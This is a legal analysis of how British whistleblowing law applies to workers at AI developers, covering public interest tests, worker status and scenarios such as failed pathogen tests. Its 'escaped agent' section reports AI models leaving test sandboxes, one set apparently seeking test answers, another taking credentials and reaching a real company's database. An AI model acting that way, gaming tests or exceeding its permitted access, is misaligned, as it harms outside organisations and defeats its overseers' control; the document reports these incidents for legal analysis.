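Britain has no statute devoted to AI safety. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that many existing laws may apply to AI but called the overall picture "patchy and confused". No single body co-ordinates regulation. The committee urged the government to introduce a dedicated AI Bill and set up a new regulator. The government had two months to respond.

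The government had no AI Bill when the committee reported. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, had introduced private members' bills in 2023 and 2025 to create an AI regulator, but neither became law. A bill would make little difference to a whistleblower until it came into force, because its duties would not bind anyone before then.

Under *Eiger*, breaking a voluntary commitment does not breach a legal obligation unless some other law makes the commitment binding. This applies to the pledge to publish safety frameworks that leading AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, which the British government co-hosted.

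The Joint Committee on Human Rights also complained that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A whistleblower at a developer can still be protected when this happens, because category (b) covers a failure by any "person", not only her employer. If she tells her manager that a hospital is about to use the company's model in a way that breaches the hospital's duties to patients, she can rely on the hospital's breach.

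### Health and safety law

Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is probably the most useful British law for someone warning about a dangerous model. It requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their workforce to health or safety risks. Breaching this duty is a criminal offence, so a worker can rely on category (a) as well as (b).

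The Court of Appeal interpreted "risks" broadly in *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993). The museum had not properly maintained its air-conditioning system, which contained the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. It argued that the prosecution had to prove the bacterium had got into the air outside, where passers-by could inhale it. The court disagreed, because a risk means a "possibility of danger", and exposing the public to that possibility was enough.

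This could let a worker avoid relying on the word "likely" in the health or safety category. The company may breach section 3 by exposing people to a 5% chance of mass death, even though the deaths are unlikely. The worker would then be reporting a present breach, so *Kraus*, which concerned future breaches, would not rule out protection.

However, section 3 covers only real risks, not "fanciful or hypothetical" ones. The Court of Appeal held this in *R v Porter* (2008), when it quashed the conviction of a head teacher prosecuted after a three-year-old boy jumped from playground steps and later died. An AI developer would argue that loss of control is fanciful or hypothetical, so the worker would need evidence that the risk is real.

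A developer could also argue that it had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. It would have to prove this in a prosecution, which suggests that a worker should not need to disprove it before she speaks up. It is harder to say whether a risk created by a model's users comes from the way the developer runs its business. The worker can argue that it does, because deciding what to release, and with what safeguards, is part of running that business, but none of the cases discussed here applies section 3 to an AI model.

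The pathogen test fits section 3 well. The company plans to release the model next week, and the trials suggest the model's safeguards will often fail, so the researcher can say that the company is likely to expose the public to a risk. The loss-of-control warning has the same weakness here as under the health or safety category, because the researcher does not say that the company has adopted the practice he fears.

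### Online safety, data protection and negligence

The Online Safety Act 2023 could help a worker who is worried about a chatbot's output. As Parliament passed it, the Act requires search services, and services where users share content with each other, to assess and reduce the risks from illegal content and material that harms children. A chatbot that searches the web can be covered, but one that only responds to a single user may not be. Where the Act applies, a worker who learns that the company skipped its risk assessment has a definite breach to report, even if the chatbot has harmed no one.

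Data protection law applies to any developer that trains models on personal data or stores users' conversations. The developer must have a lawful basis for using the data and must keep it secure, and it generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a serious leak. These duties are clear, but they protect people's information, so a developer could comply with all of them while selling a model that helps novices make pathogens.

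The duty to take reasonable care in negligence is also a legal obligation, the most flexible of these duties but the hardest to rely on. A victim can sue only after suffering harm, so a developer could argue that careless testing does not breach the duty until somebody gets hurt. The worker could reply that the test in section 43B is whether a person has failed, or is likely to fail, to comply with an obligation, not whether anyone can sue yet. The cases discussed here do not settle the point. The worker would also have to address the courts' reluctance to make one person liable for another's deliberate crime.

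### Foreign law

Under subsection (2) of *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43B*, a failure can count wherever it happens and whichever country's law applies to it. The scientist in *Twist DX*, for example, said that a flu test did not meet American regulatory requirements, and his witness statement listed the relevant regulations and legal obligations over three and a half pages.

This matters for AI because other governments have passed the kind of law that Britain lacks. But subsection (2) does not extend the reach of a foreign statute. The person who fails to comply must be "subject" to the obligation, so a worker in London cannot rely on a Californian duty that binds neither her employer nor anyone else involved, but she can report a breach by her employer's American parent company.

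The EU's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the most serious risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The enforcement date should matter less to a whistleblower than to the company, because the legal obligation exists before anyone can fine the company for breaching it.

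The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. When a worker reports a danger in an internal experiment, the company may therefore not yet have had a duty under the Act. In the pathogen test, the release date again helps the researcher. If the company sells in the EU, she can say it is likely to put a model on the market next week without addressing a serious risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more useful to someone reporting a broken safety commitment. It requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, so what would otherwise be only company policy can become legally binding. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up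 to $1 million for each violation.

### The shortened testing

There are several ways in which breaking the safety framework's promise of six weeks of testing might be unlawful.

The company may have made the same promise in a contract. If it agreed with a bank to test every model according to its framework, cutting the testing short would breach that agreement. A member of the public probably couldn't sue over a safety framework on a public website, because readers usually aren't asked to do anything in return for its promises. By contrast, in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, a case from the 1890s, a company had to pay £100 to a woman who caught flu after using its remedy as its advertisement directed, because it had offered the money to people who did something in return.

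The promise might also have become misleading. It was not false when published if the company meant to keep it, but suppose the company then cut the testing and kept telling customers that every model gets six weeks. British consumer law bans misleading claims that are likely to affect what people buy, and a deliberate lie to win a contract could be fraud. The evaluator didn't mention any such claim, so he would have to show that he had one in mind.

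SB 53 gives him the most direct argument, if the developer is large enough for it to apply. The company might reply that the six-week period was optional and not part of the framework the statute requires. It might also have changed the framework first, which SB 53 allows if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. If the current version on its website already gave the period as one week, *Korashi* suggests that a professional evaluator should have checked it.

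He could also cite the EU's AI Act, but it doesn't set how long an evaluation must last. He would have to explain why one week was too short to evaluate this model, and he gave no such explanation.

The outcome therefore depends on what he believed when he spoke. If he knew that California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, he has a good argument that his message falls within category (b), even though he did not mention the statute. If he only thought that a responsible company keeps its word, he is in the same position as Korshunova. He could have avoided the doubt by adding, "I think this breaches SB 53, which requires us to follow our framework."

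### The escaped agent

The freelance tester reports that the company's AI agent left a test environment and entered another firm's server. Two developers disclosed real incidents of this kind in July 2026. In one, OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems because, according to OpenAI (2026), they were looking for the answers to the test they were taking.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been asked to break into fictional companies and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor its testing partner had known about this. In the most serious incident, a model took passwords and other credentials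 and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

If a person had done this deliberately, it would have been a crime. Section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law, so it cannot commit the offence. Liability depends on the intent and knowledge of the people who set it running.

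The intent need not be directed at any particular computer (see *Computer misuse offences*). An engineer who told an agent to break into whatever it could find might therefore be guilty even if he had never heard of the firm it attacked. But people who run a security test normally intend the agent to attack simulated machines that they are entitled to attack. If they don't know that it can reach real ones, they don't know that any access is unauthorised. Anthropic says its staff were in that position.

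| What the company's staff knew | Have they committed the section 1 offence? | Evidence that would help the tester |
|---|---|---|
| They told the agent to enter the other firm's server without permission | Yes | The instructions |
| They saw that it had got in and set it running again to continue | Probably | Logs showing when they noticed |
| They knew it might escape but took no precautions | Probably not | Earlier warnings, which would support a negligence argument |
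| They believed it had no internet access | No | None for this offence |

American law raises a similar difficulty. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some legal experts think any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, because the systems acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack other networks. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security executive at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers' position to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. That comparison describes carelessness, which section 1 does not punish.

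The offence in section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 is easier to commit, because a person can be guilty of obtaining personal data without permission if he acts recklessly. If the server held personal data, and staff had seen earlier escapes but ran the agent again without checking its connections, the tester could argue that they knowingly took the risk of another escape.

She doesn't have to prove any of these offences, because a reasonable belief that her information tends to show one is enough. In *Babula*, Lord Justice Wall thought it "unrealistic" to expect ordinary employees to know the criminal law in detail, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal quoted the passage in *Twist DX*. An office worker who learned that the company's software had broken into another firm's server could reasonably think someone had committed a crime.

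A professional tester may find this harder. Security testers depend on the owner's permission to keep their work legal, so she probably knows that the offence requires knowledge. If she also knew that the escape had surprised everyone at the company, her belief that a crime had been committed might not be reasonable. If she did not know who had started the agent or what they had told it to do, the break-in would be good evidence for her belief.

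She can fall back on the legal obligation category, because many civil duties do not depend on intent. The company may have failed to take reasonable care in containing its agent. The other firm may have failed to keep personal data secure, as the school in *Bolton School* may have, and category (b) covers that firm's failures too. Under *Eiger*, she must have had some such duty in mind when she wrote, unless the breach was obvious. Intruding into someone else's server is much closer to an obvious breach than using a colleague's password.

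The European Commission's response also supports her. In October 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the incidents, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc describes, by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

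It is uncertain whether the AI Act applies, because both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An inquiry would make it hard for an employer to say that no reasonable person could suspect a breach, though it does not establish one. A tester who spoke up after the news broke could say that she had relied on that news.

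Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wants more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. His position gives the tester no additional duty to rely on until Parliament or a regulator acts on it.

### Withheld test results

Category (f) covers the deliberate concealment of information that tends to show one of the other relevant failures. Suppose the manager in the pathogen test receives the researcher's email and deletes the 30 failures from the safety report that goes to the board. If the researcher reports this to a director, she can rely on the concealment as well as the danger.

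The hidden results need only "tend to show" a danger, so the researcher's disclosure can qualify even if a full investigation would have found the model safe. An alarming test result often has an innocent explanation, but the board can't look for one unless someone reports the result.

The concealment has to be deliberate, so forgetting to include a result does not count, and taking a few days to check it probably doesn't either. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. An employee who had called that delay a cover-up would have had a weak case. Her case would have been much stronger if managers had decided never to tell the organisations, two of which had not noticed the intrusions.

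Keeping a result confidential is less clear-cut. A developer may have a good reason not to publish the exact prompts that defeat its safeguards, since publishing them would help attackers. Hiding the failure rate from its own board, or from a regulator that had asked for it, would be harder to justify. Section 43B doesn't specify from whom the information must be concealed, so a tribunal would probably look at who needed it and why the company held it back.

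### Environmental damage and miscarriages of justice

AI developers need large data centres, which use a lot of electricity and often a lot of water. Category (e) covers environmental damage even if it is lawful, so a valid permit would not prevent a disclosure from qualifying. An engineer who reports that warm water from a data centre is killing fish in a river has a straightforward case. She would have a harder case if she reported only that training a model uses electricity and so adds to climate change, because one company's share of the damage is small and difficult to trace. Figures for a particular site, such as the emissions from its gas generators, would strengthen her case.

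A dangerous model could also damage the environment, for example by helping someone make a disease that kills trees or wild birds. A warning about this might qualify under category (e) even if the disease could not infect people, provided that damage was likely.

Category (c), miscarriages of justice, will rarely matter to people who test models for catastrophic risks, but it could matter a great deal to someone whose company sells AI to the police or the courts. The Post Office, for example, prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters using evidence from Horizon, its faulty accounting software. An employee who knew that their company's face-recognition tool often picked out the wrong person, and that prosecutors were relying on it, could report a likely miscarriage of justice without giving details of any defendant's case.

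### Sexual harassment as a precedent

Sexual harassment became a separate category on 6 April 2026, the first addition to the list since 1998. The new category may apply directly to some AI products. If employees used a company's image generator to make sexualised pictures of a colleague, a worker who reported this could rely on it without working out which other law those employees had broken.

The amendment also shows that Parliament is willing to name a particular harm even when existing categories cover much of it. Campaigners could ask Parliament to do the same for serious risks from AI. A new category could use the word "risk" to avoid the argument about what "likely" means. It could also cover breaches of a published safety framework, which would protect the evaluator in the shortened testing example whether or not he had heard of SB 53.

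AI risk would be harder to define, though, because people who work on AI disagree about which of its dangers are serious, whereas sexual harassment already had a settled meaning in equality law. A badly drafted category might weaken the protection workers have now. Employers could argue that Parliament would not have added AI risks to the list if the health or safety category already covered them, so Parliament would need to state in the amendment that the existing categories remain as wide as before.

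## What the public interest requirement adds

A worker with solid evidence of danger is protected only if she reasonably believed that her disclosure was in the public interest. Parliament added this requirement in 2013 to keep workers' private disputes with their employers out of the Act. It rarely prevents a warning about danger to the public from being protected, but it can when the worker also wants something for herself.

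### Parkins v Sodexho and the 2013 amendment

Mr Parkins started work for Sodexho in January 2000, and the company dismissed him in April. His job included operating a buffing machine. He said he had complained that he had no supervisor on site in the evenings and had to phone one elsewhere if anything went wrong. He considered this a breach of his contract and of health and safety law. The company said it dismissed him for refusing instructions.

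Mr Parkins had not worked at Sodexho long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal, so he claimed as a whistleblower. The employment tribunal refused him interim relief, partly because it thought a complaint about his own contract could not count as a disclosure about a breach of a legal obligation. In *Mr M Parkins v Sodexho Ltd* (2001), the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed. It saw "no real basis" for treating contractual duties differently from other legal obligations, and sent his application back without deciding why he had lost his job.

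An employee can describe almost any grievance at work as a breach of contract, because every employment contract includes a duty not to destroy the trust between employer and employee. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2013), some lawyers started adding a whistleblowing claim to every dismissal case, however weak the supposed disclosure, because these claims have no qualifying period and no cap on compensation. Vince Cable, the Business Secretary, promised in 2011 to close this "loophole" (Pigott, *Plugging the leaks*, 2013).

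Section 17 of the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 inserted the words "is made in the public interest" into section 43B, for disclosures made from 25 June 2013. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) give a worker receiving too little holiday pay as an example of a personal matter.

Parliament considered a narrower solution, which would have excluded only contractual duties owed solely to the worker making the complaint. The minister, Norman Lamb, opposed it because he thought a breach of a worker's own contract could sometimes matter to the public. He also pointed out that Parkins could have presented his complaint as one about health and safety, so the narrower solution would not have excluded it. Lord Justice Underhill later set out Lamb's reasons in *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017), the leading Court of Appeal decision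 on the amendment.

The requirement therefore applies to every category, including danger. Savage warned in *The Public Interest in Public Interest Disclosure*, while the bill was before Parliament, that the change would make the law weaker and unnecessarily complex. He had a point about complexity, because people who warn about serious dangers must now also prove an element that Parliament designed for disputes about pay.

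### Good faith

Until 2013, most disclosures also had to be made in good faith to be protected. In *Street v Derbyshire Unemployed Workers' Centre* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a worker failed this test if her main purpose was something other than correcting the wrong, such as hurting someone she disliked, even if her warning was true and important.

Section 18 of the 2013 Act removed the good faith requirement, so bad faith is now only a ground for cutting compensation by up to 25%. In *Chesterton*, Underhill LJ inferred from this that Parliament must have expected some workers to act in bad faith while reasonably believing that their disclosure was in the public interest, since otherwise there would never be an award to reduce.

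### Chesterton v Nurmohamed

Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of Chestertons, a London estate agency. In early 2013 the company introduced a new commission system based largely on each office's profits. He expected it to cut his earnings, so he began checking the internal accounts. In August he told a director that the company was "manipulating the accounts to the benefit of the shareholders". He pointed, for example, to a charge for staff bonuses that nobody had received. He later said that the company had misstated costs and liabilities by £2 million to £3 million, and that this had affected the earnings of more than 100 senior managers.

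Chestertons dismissed him in October. It admitted that the dismissal was unfair in the ordinary sense but denied that he was a whistleblower. The employment tribunal found that he was mostly concerned about himself but also had the other managers in mind. It held that he reasonably believed his disclosures were in the public interest.

On appeal, the company argued that a disclosure must serve people outside the workplace, however many colleagues it helps. Public Concern at Work, a charity that intervened in the case, argued that helping one other person is enough. Underhill LJ rejected both rules. Under the charity's rule, a worker who complained about his holiday pay could gain protection just because the company had hired a second person with the same problem. In his view, tribunals should look mainly at what kind of interest is at stake, and a private interest doesn't become public merely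 because several people share it. Underhill LJ did not rule out that numbers alone could be enough, but he expected tribunals to be cautious about relying on them.

A tribunal has to ask two questions:

1. When the worker made the disclosure, did he believe that it was in the public interest?
2. If so, was that belief reasonable?

Reasonable people can disagree about the second question, so the tribunal must not simply substitute its own opinion. To help answer it, Underhill LJ adopted four factors suggested by Nurmohamed's barrister:

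- **Numbers:** how many people's interests the disclosure served.
- **The interest:** how important those interests were, and how directly the wrongdoing affected them.
- **The wrongdoing:** whether it was deliberate, which points towards public interest more than an accident does.
- **The wrongdoer:** how large or prominent it was.

He called the list "a useful tool", but a worker does not need all four factors in her favour. Nurmohamed won because he had alleged that a prominent business had deliberately misstated millions of pounds. Internal accounts also feed into the accounts a company must publish. Those features supported the tribunal's conclusion even if it had relied too heavily on the number of managers.

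### Motives and later reasons

A worker doesn't have to speak up *because* she wants to help the public. Underhill LJ distinguished acting "in the belief" that something is true from being motivated by that belief. He doubted that the public interest had to be any part of her motive, though he thought the difference would seldom matter in practice. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes the test more strictly than the judgment does, as requiring the public interest to be part of the motivation.

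A worker does not need to have worked out all her reasons when she makes the disclosure. The Act requires her to believe that it is in the public interest, but she need not believe this for any particular reason. The tribunal in *Chesterton* disregarded possible buyers of the business, whom false accounts might mislead, because Nurmohamed had not been thinking of them. His barrister suggested that this was a mistake, and Underhill LJ's reasoning supports that view. A worker can use a reason she thought of later to show that her belief was reasonable. But if she cannot give any credible reason for having held the belief at the time, the tribunal may doubt that she held it.

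In *Ibrahim v HCA International Limited* (2019), the Court of Appeal applied the same two questions to a complaint about a worker's own reputation. A hospital translator said he had lost his job for complaining to management that he had been defamed. According to the Whistleblowing International Network's summary, the court sent the case back for the tribunal to consider whether he reasonably believed that his disclosure was in the public interest. The decision does not establish that he did, but it shows that a tribunal must properly consider both questions even when a complaint is this personal.

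In *Mr A Dobbie v Paula Felton t/a Feltons Solicitors* (2021), an Employment Appeal Tribunal case, Dobbie, a consultant at a law firm, had sent emails suggesting that the firm had overcharged a single client, one of its most important. According to Gateley's *Dobbie v Paula Felton t/a Feltons Solicitors*, he had referred to the client's bills to support a request for higher fees. The employment tribunal accepted that he reasonably believed the firm had broken a legal obligation, but held that he saw it as a private matter. Judge Tayler sent the case back because the tribunal's reasons did not show that it had applied the right test.

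The judge gave the example of a nurse who reports one mistake in giving a drug to one patient. The hospital deals with it at once, the mistake is unlikely to recur, and the public never finds out. The report can still be in the public interest, because people in general have an interest in the proper care of patients. He also thought that Parliament must have expected disclosures in the listed categories to concern the public quite often, and that it had amended the Act to exclude those that serve only private interests.

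A tribunal had already decided that two of Dobbie's disclosures were protected, but in *Mr A Dobbie vs Ms Paula Felton trading as Feltons Solicitors* (2023), the Employment Tribunal dismissed his claim because the firm had not subjected him to detriment for making them.

Judge Tayler identified one purpose that would probably defeat a claim. If a worker tells his employer that it is discharging harmful waste, and does so to help it hide the pollution, it is hard to see how he makes the disclosure in the public interest. An AI engineer would have the same problem if he told his manager that a model had failed its pathogen tests and suggested leaving the results out of the report to the board.

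### Applying the four factors to AI

None of the cases discussed here applies these factors to an AI developer, but a warning about danger to the public should meet the requirement easily. In the pathogen test, the model could endanger a very large number of people, and their interest in staying alive is extremely important. The researcher doesn't need to use the words "public interest" in her email.

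The factor concerning wrongdoing is hard to apply to dangers that no law forbids, because the developer may have done nothing wrong. But Underhill LJ used "wrongdoing" only as a convenient label for the matters listed in section 43B, and he acknowledged in a footnote that one of them might arise without anyone being at fault. A danger that is nobody's fault should therefore be able to qualify based on the other factors. If the company releases the model after reading the researcher's email, any resulting danger will also be harder to describe as accidental.

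A developer's size may be a poor guide to how much harm it could do. A company with ten employees can release a model that millions of people download, so a tribunal that looked only at staff numbers would underestimate the public interest. Nurmohamed's barrister himself said that the wrongdoer's size should not be given too much weight.

The loss-of-control warning should also meet the public interest requirement. The researcher could reasonably believe that telling the board about a 5% chance of losing control of a powerful system would benefit the public, even if most experts thought his estimate too high. A 5% chance may still be too low to meet the separate requirement that a danger be "likely".

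In the shortened testing example, the company might describe the cut from six weeks to one as an internal scheduling matter. But it published its safety framework to show people outside the company how it would manage severe risks, so the evaluator could reasonably think those people had an interest in whether it kept its promise. He would still have difficulty identifying a relevant failure.

The escaped agent affected one other firm, and perhaps nobody intended it to. Both facts make the public interest argument weaker than it would be for a deliberate attack on thousands of people, but *Dobbie* shows that one victim can be enough. Other companies also have an obvious interest in whether an AI developer can keep its agents out of their servers.

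A tester who complains about her own health is in a less certain position. If she tells her manager that reading violent model outputs all day is making her ill, her complaint could fall within the health or safety category, since she is an "individual", but the company could argue that it serves only her own interest. She would have a stronger case if she reported that the company gave hundreds of testers the same work without support, particularly if it knew that some had become ill. Even then, *Chesterton* suggests that the tribunal should consider how serious the harm was and whether the company had ignored it, as well as how many testers were affected.

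### When a safety warning is also a private complaint

Nurmohamed's case helps people who raise safety concerns while pursuing their own interests, since he was checking the accounts to protect his commission. If an AI researcher loses a promotion to a colleague and then tells the director that the colleague approved a dangerous model, her resentment doesn't disqualify the warning from protection.

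The researcher must still have believed that her disclosure was in the public interest. If she spends three paragraphs on her career and mentions the model only to show that she would have done the job better, the tribunal may decide that she held no such belief. The first tribunal in *Dobbie* said the wording of the claimant's email helped it most, because his later research into the law made it hard to tell what he had thought when he wrote it. The researcher would do better to report the danger in a separate message and explain there who the model could hurt.

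Disputes over computing power are harder. AI researchers need large amounts of it to run experiments, and a safety team may complain that the company has given another team the share it promised them. If the researchers are worried only about finishing their own projects, the complaint looks similar to one about commission, and it remains private even if ten of them share it. They could cite *Underwood v Wincanton*, in which the EAT held that a complaint about contract terms affecting a group of employees could qualify, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Blowing the whistle about contractual terms*. But the Court of Appeal has since told tribunals to be cautious about relying on numbers alone.

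A better comparison comes from *Chesterton*, where the company's barrister accepted that a complaint about doctors' excessive hours could be in the public interest, even though it also served the doctors, because tired doctors put patients at risk. Similarly, the safety team could say that without the computing power it cannot finish testing a model before its public release. The team would still need to show that this endangered someone or broke a legal obligation.

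A researcher who is leaving for a rival company may gain if his warning delays his old employer's next release. He can still reasonably believe that the warning is in the public interest, even if he also wants to delay a competitor. But the timing could damage his case. If he had known about the danger for six months and mentioned it only after accepting the new job, the company would argue that he never thought it mattered to the public. He might answer that he had been afraid to speak while he depended on his salary.

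If a delayed release would reduce the value of the researcher's shares in his employer, speaking up could cost him money, which suggests that he is sincere. If he instead holds shares in the rival, the tribunal has more reason to question his good faith and could reduce his compensation. But his claim would fail on the public interest requirement only if he did not believe that the disclosure was in the public interest, or if that belief was unreasonable.

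### Secrecy about a model's weaknesses

An AI developer could also argue that the public is safer if nobody reveals how to defeat a model's safeguards. This is a serious objection to publishing the exact prompts that worked, because other people could use them before the developer fixes the problem. But the developer needs the information to fix it, so the argument is a poor reason not to tell the developer.

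The objection mainly concerns the choice of recipient. As Underhill LJ explained in *Chesterton*, section 43B defines a qualifying disclosure essentially by its subject matter, while sections 43C to 43H deal with who may receive it. The conditions are much stricter when a worker goes to the press. Russell-Cooke's *Reforms take effect but spotlight stays on whistleblowing* (2013) gives examples, such as that the worker has already told the employer, or has reason to fear reprisals or the destruction of evidence. A tribunal can consider the danger of publicity when it applies those conditions, without deciding that the weakness was unsuitable for disclosure to anyone.

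Section 43B leaves the developer some room for argument, because the disclosure itself must be "made in the public interest". If a researcher posted a working method of attack online, a tribunal could ask whether she reasonably believed that posting it would help the public. In all four example disclosures, however, the worker reports to the company, so secrecy is no reason to deny that they qualify. Judge Tayler's nurse also served the public by telling only her employer. A researcher who needs to report outside the company can often say how frequently the safeguards failed without including the prompts.

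### What the 2025 review found

In July 2025 the government published Grant Thornton's *Understanding the Effectiveness of the Whistleblowing Framework in Great Britain*, which the previous government had commissioned. The accountancy firm reviewed 67 publications, ran six focus groups and interviewed 35 people in late 2023. The interviewees were 14 whistleblowers, 8 employers' representatives and 13 representatives of "prescribed persons", the regulators and other bodies that the government designates to receive disclosures. The firm also tried using an AI model to extract information from 6,784 tribunal documents, but discarded the results because they were too inaccurate.

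The review is better evidence of how people understand the law than of how tribunals apply it. Grant Thornton did not assess the case law or reach an overall conclusion about whether the system works. It warned that its material was mostly critical, and only two people attended the employers' focus group.

Participants and some of the publications described "public interest" as vague and subjective, and regulators found it hard to explain. One employer's representative thought the same bad behaviour might be a matter of public interest if a senior manager was responsible but not if a junior employee was. Another said disclosures qualify more easily in the public sector. That belief would worry staff at AI developers, which are mostly private companies, but *Chesterton* concerned a private company.

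There were similar complaints about "reasonable belief". One academic publication called the test too subjective and vague, while others suggested that workers may lack the information or expertise to form a reasonable belief, or may struggle to prove that they had one. The review describes the test as a belief that the information is true, which is stricter than the EAT's approach in *Soh*. It also links the removal of the good faith condition to a Whistleblowing Commission report and a government consultation, but the condition had already been removed when the Commission reported in November 2013 and the government responded to the consultation in June 2014. These errors are some evidence for the participants' complaint that the law is confusing.

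The suggested changes included rewriting the definition of public interest, creating a statutory code of practice to explain it, and removing the requirement. The Grant Thornton appendices also list a suggestion to address the "apparent need to raise perfect concerns" under the reasonable belief test. Grant Thornton did not endorse any of these ideas or assess whether they would work.

Removing the public interest requirement would let workers use the Act for purely contractual disputes again, unless Parliament replaced it with the narrower exclusion that Lamb rejected. Removal would also help little with most AI safety warnings, for which the word "likely" or the list of relevant failures is a bigger obstacle. A code of practice could help more if it included examples from private companies, such as a researcher who reports a failed safety test while arguing with her manager about a promotion.

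## Employees, agency staff and contractors at AI developers

A warning can meet every condition in section 43B and still be unprotected because the person who gave it was not a worker. This matters in AI because agency testers, contractors and home-based data labellers do much of the work alongside salaried researchers. The Act can protect them as employees, as limb (b) workers, or as workers under one of the categories in section 43K's extended definition.

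| Route | Who it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Someone with a contract of employment or apprenticeship | A salaried safety researcher |
| Limb (b) worker | Someone who contracts to do work personally for a company that is not her client or customer | A contractor who works as part of the safety team |
| Section 43K(1)(a) | Someone supplied by a third party on terms he did not largely set himself | An agency evaluator |
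| Section 43K(1)(b) | Someone who works away from the company's premises and would be a limb (b) worker if she had to do the work personally | A data labeller who may send a substitute |
| Section 43K(1)(d) | Someone on a training placement without an employment contract | A research fellow placed with a developer |

Other parts of section 43K deal with people in the health service. In *Whistleblowing protection*, Pigott calls the result of successive amendments "a complex web of provisions".

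The researcher in the pathogen test is an employee, so her status is not in doubt. She may still need to check which company employs her. Someone who works in London for an American developer could have a contract with its British subsidiary and a manager at the parent company. Section 43C(2) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* treats a disclosure as made to the employer if the worker followed a procedure that the employer had authorised, even if the person she told works elsewhere. A group-wide reporting line should count as such a procedure.

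### The limb (b) test

A limb (b) worker has to satisfy four conditions:

1. She has a contract, which can be written, spoken or implied.
2. Under the contract, she undertakes to do the work personally.
3. She does it for another party to the contract.
4. That party is not a client or customer of a profession or business that she carries on.

Disputes often depend on whether the company is really a customer. In *Clyde & Co LLP and another v Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the UK Supreme Court considered this for a solicitor who had become a member of the law firm Clyde & Co, with a fixed £103,000 share of its profits and a vote in choosing its management. In November 2010 she reported that the managing partner of a Tanzanian firm that worked with Clyde & Co had admitted paying bribes. Clyde & Co expelled her in January 2011 but denied punishing her for the report.

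Lady Hale held that the solicitor was a limb (b) worker. She could not offer her legal services to anyone else and was integral to the firm's business, so the firm was not her customer. The Court of Appeal had suggested that a worker must be subordinate. Lady Hale thought subordination could sometimes help to identify a worker but was not a separate requirement, and that no single test would settle every case.

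She also agreed with an earlier decision about Dr Westwood, a GP who performed hair restoration surgery for a private company. He had other work, but he did hair restoration only for that company and was part of its operation, so he was its worker. An academic who spends two days a week testing models for one developer could make the same argument.

Calling someone an "independent contractor" in a contract doesn't decide whether they are legally a worker. Uber's standard contracts described its drivers as providing transport directly to passengers, with Uber only supplying technology and taking bookings. In *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the drivers were workers and that it is wrong to treat the written agreement as the starting point. According to Lewis Silkin's *Supreme Court confirms that Uber drivers are workers*, the court described the task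 as "statutory interpretation, not contractual interpretation".

Five facts supported the Supreme Court's conclusion: Uber set the fares, imposed the contract terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, could drop drivers with poor ratings, and stopped drivers from building relationships with passengers. A data-labelling platform could exercise very similar control by fixing the pay for each task, writing all the terms, offering less work to labellers who decline tasks, removing those with low accuracy scores, and preventing labellers from contacting the AI developer.

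The *Uber* reasoning applies less clearly to a well-paid AI specialist. The court said that the legislation protects vulnerable people who have little say over their pay and conditions, which doesn't seem to describe a tester who can set her own fee. But the solicitor in *Bates van Winkelhof* also had considerable standing, and Lady Hale accepted that a professional with plenty of autonomy can be integrated closely enough into a business to be its worker. A specialist could add that whistleblowing law also protects the public, who need her warning however much she is paid. However, both cases concern the same words in section 230, so a tribunal might not accept that their purpose changes with the type of claim.

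### People supplied by an agency

Agency staff often fall outside limb (b) because they have no suitable contract with the company where they work. For whistleblowing purposes, section 43K(1)(a) covers people whom a third party introduced or supplied to do the work, if the terms of their engagement were "in practice substantially determined" by the company, the supplier or both, rather than by the workers themselves.

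In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust* (2016), the claimant was a nurse who examined victims of sexual assault at a centre run by a hospital trust. An agency employed her and handled her pay and discipline. The trust gave her an "honorary" contract, which put her under a named supervisor and allowed the trust to end the arrangement if it had concerns about the quality of care. She lost the placement in December 2013 and claimed the trust had punished her for protected disclosures.

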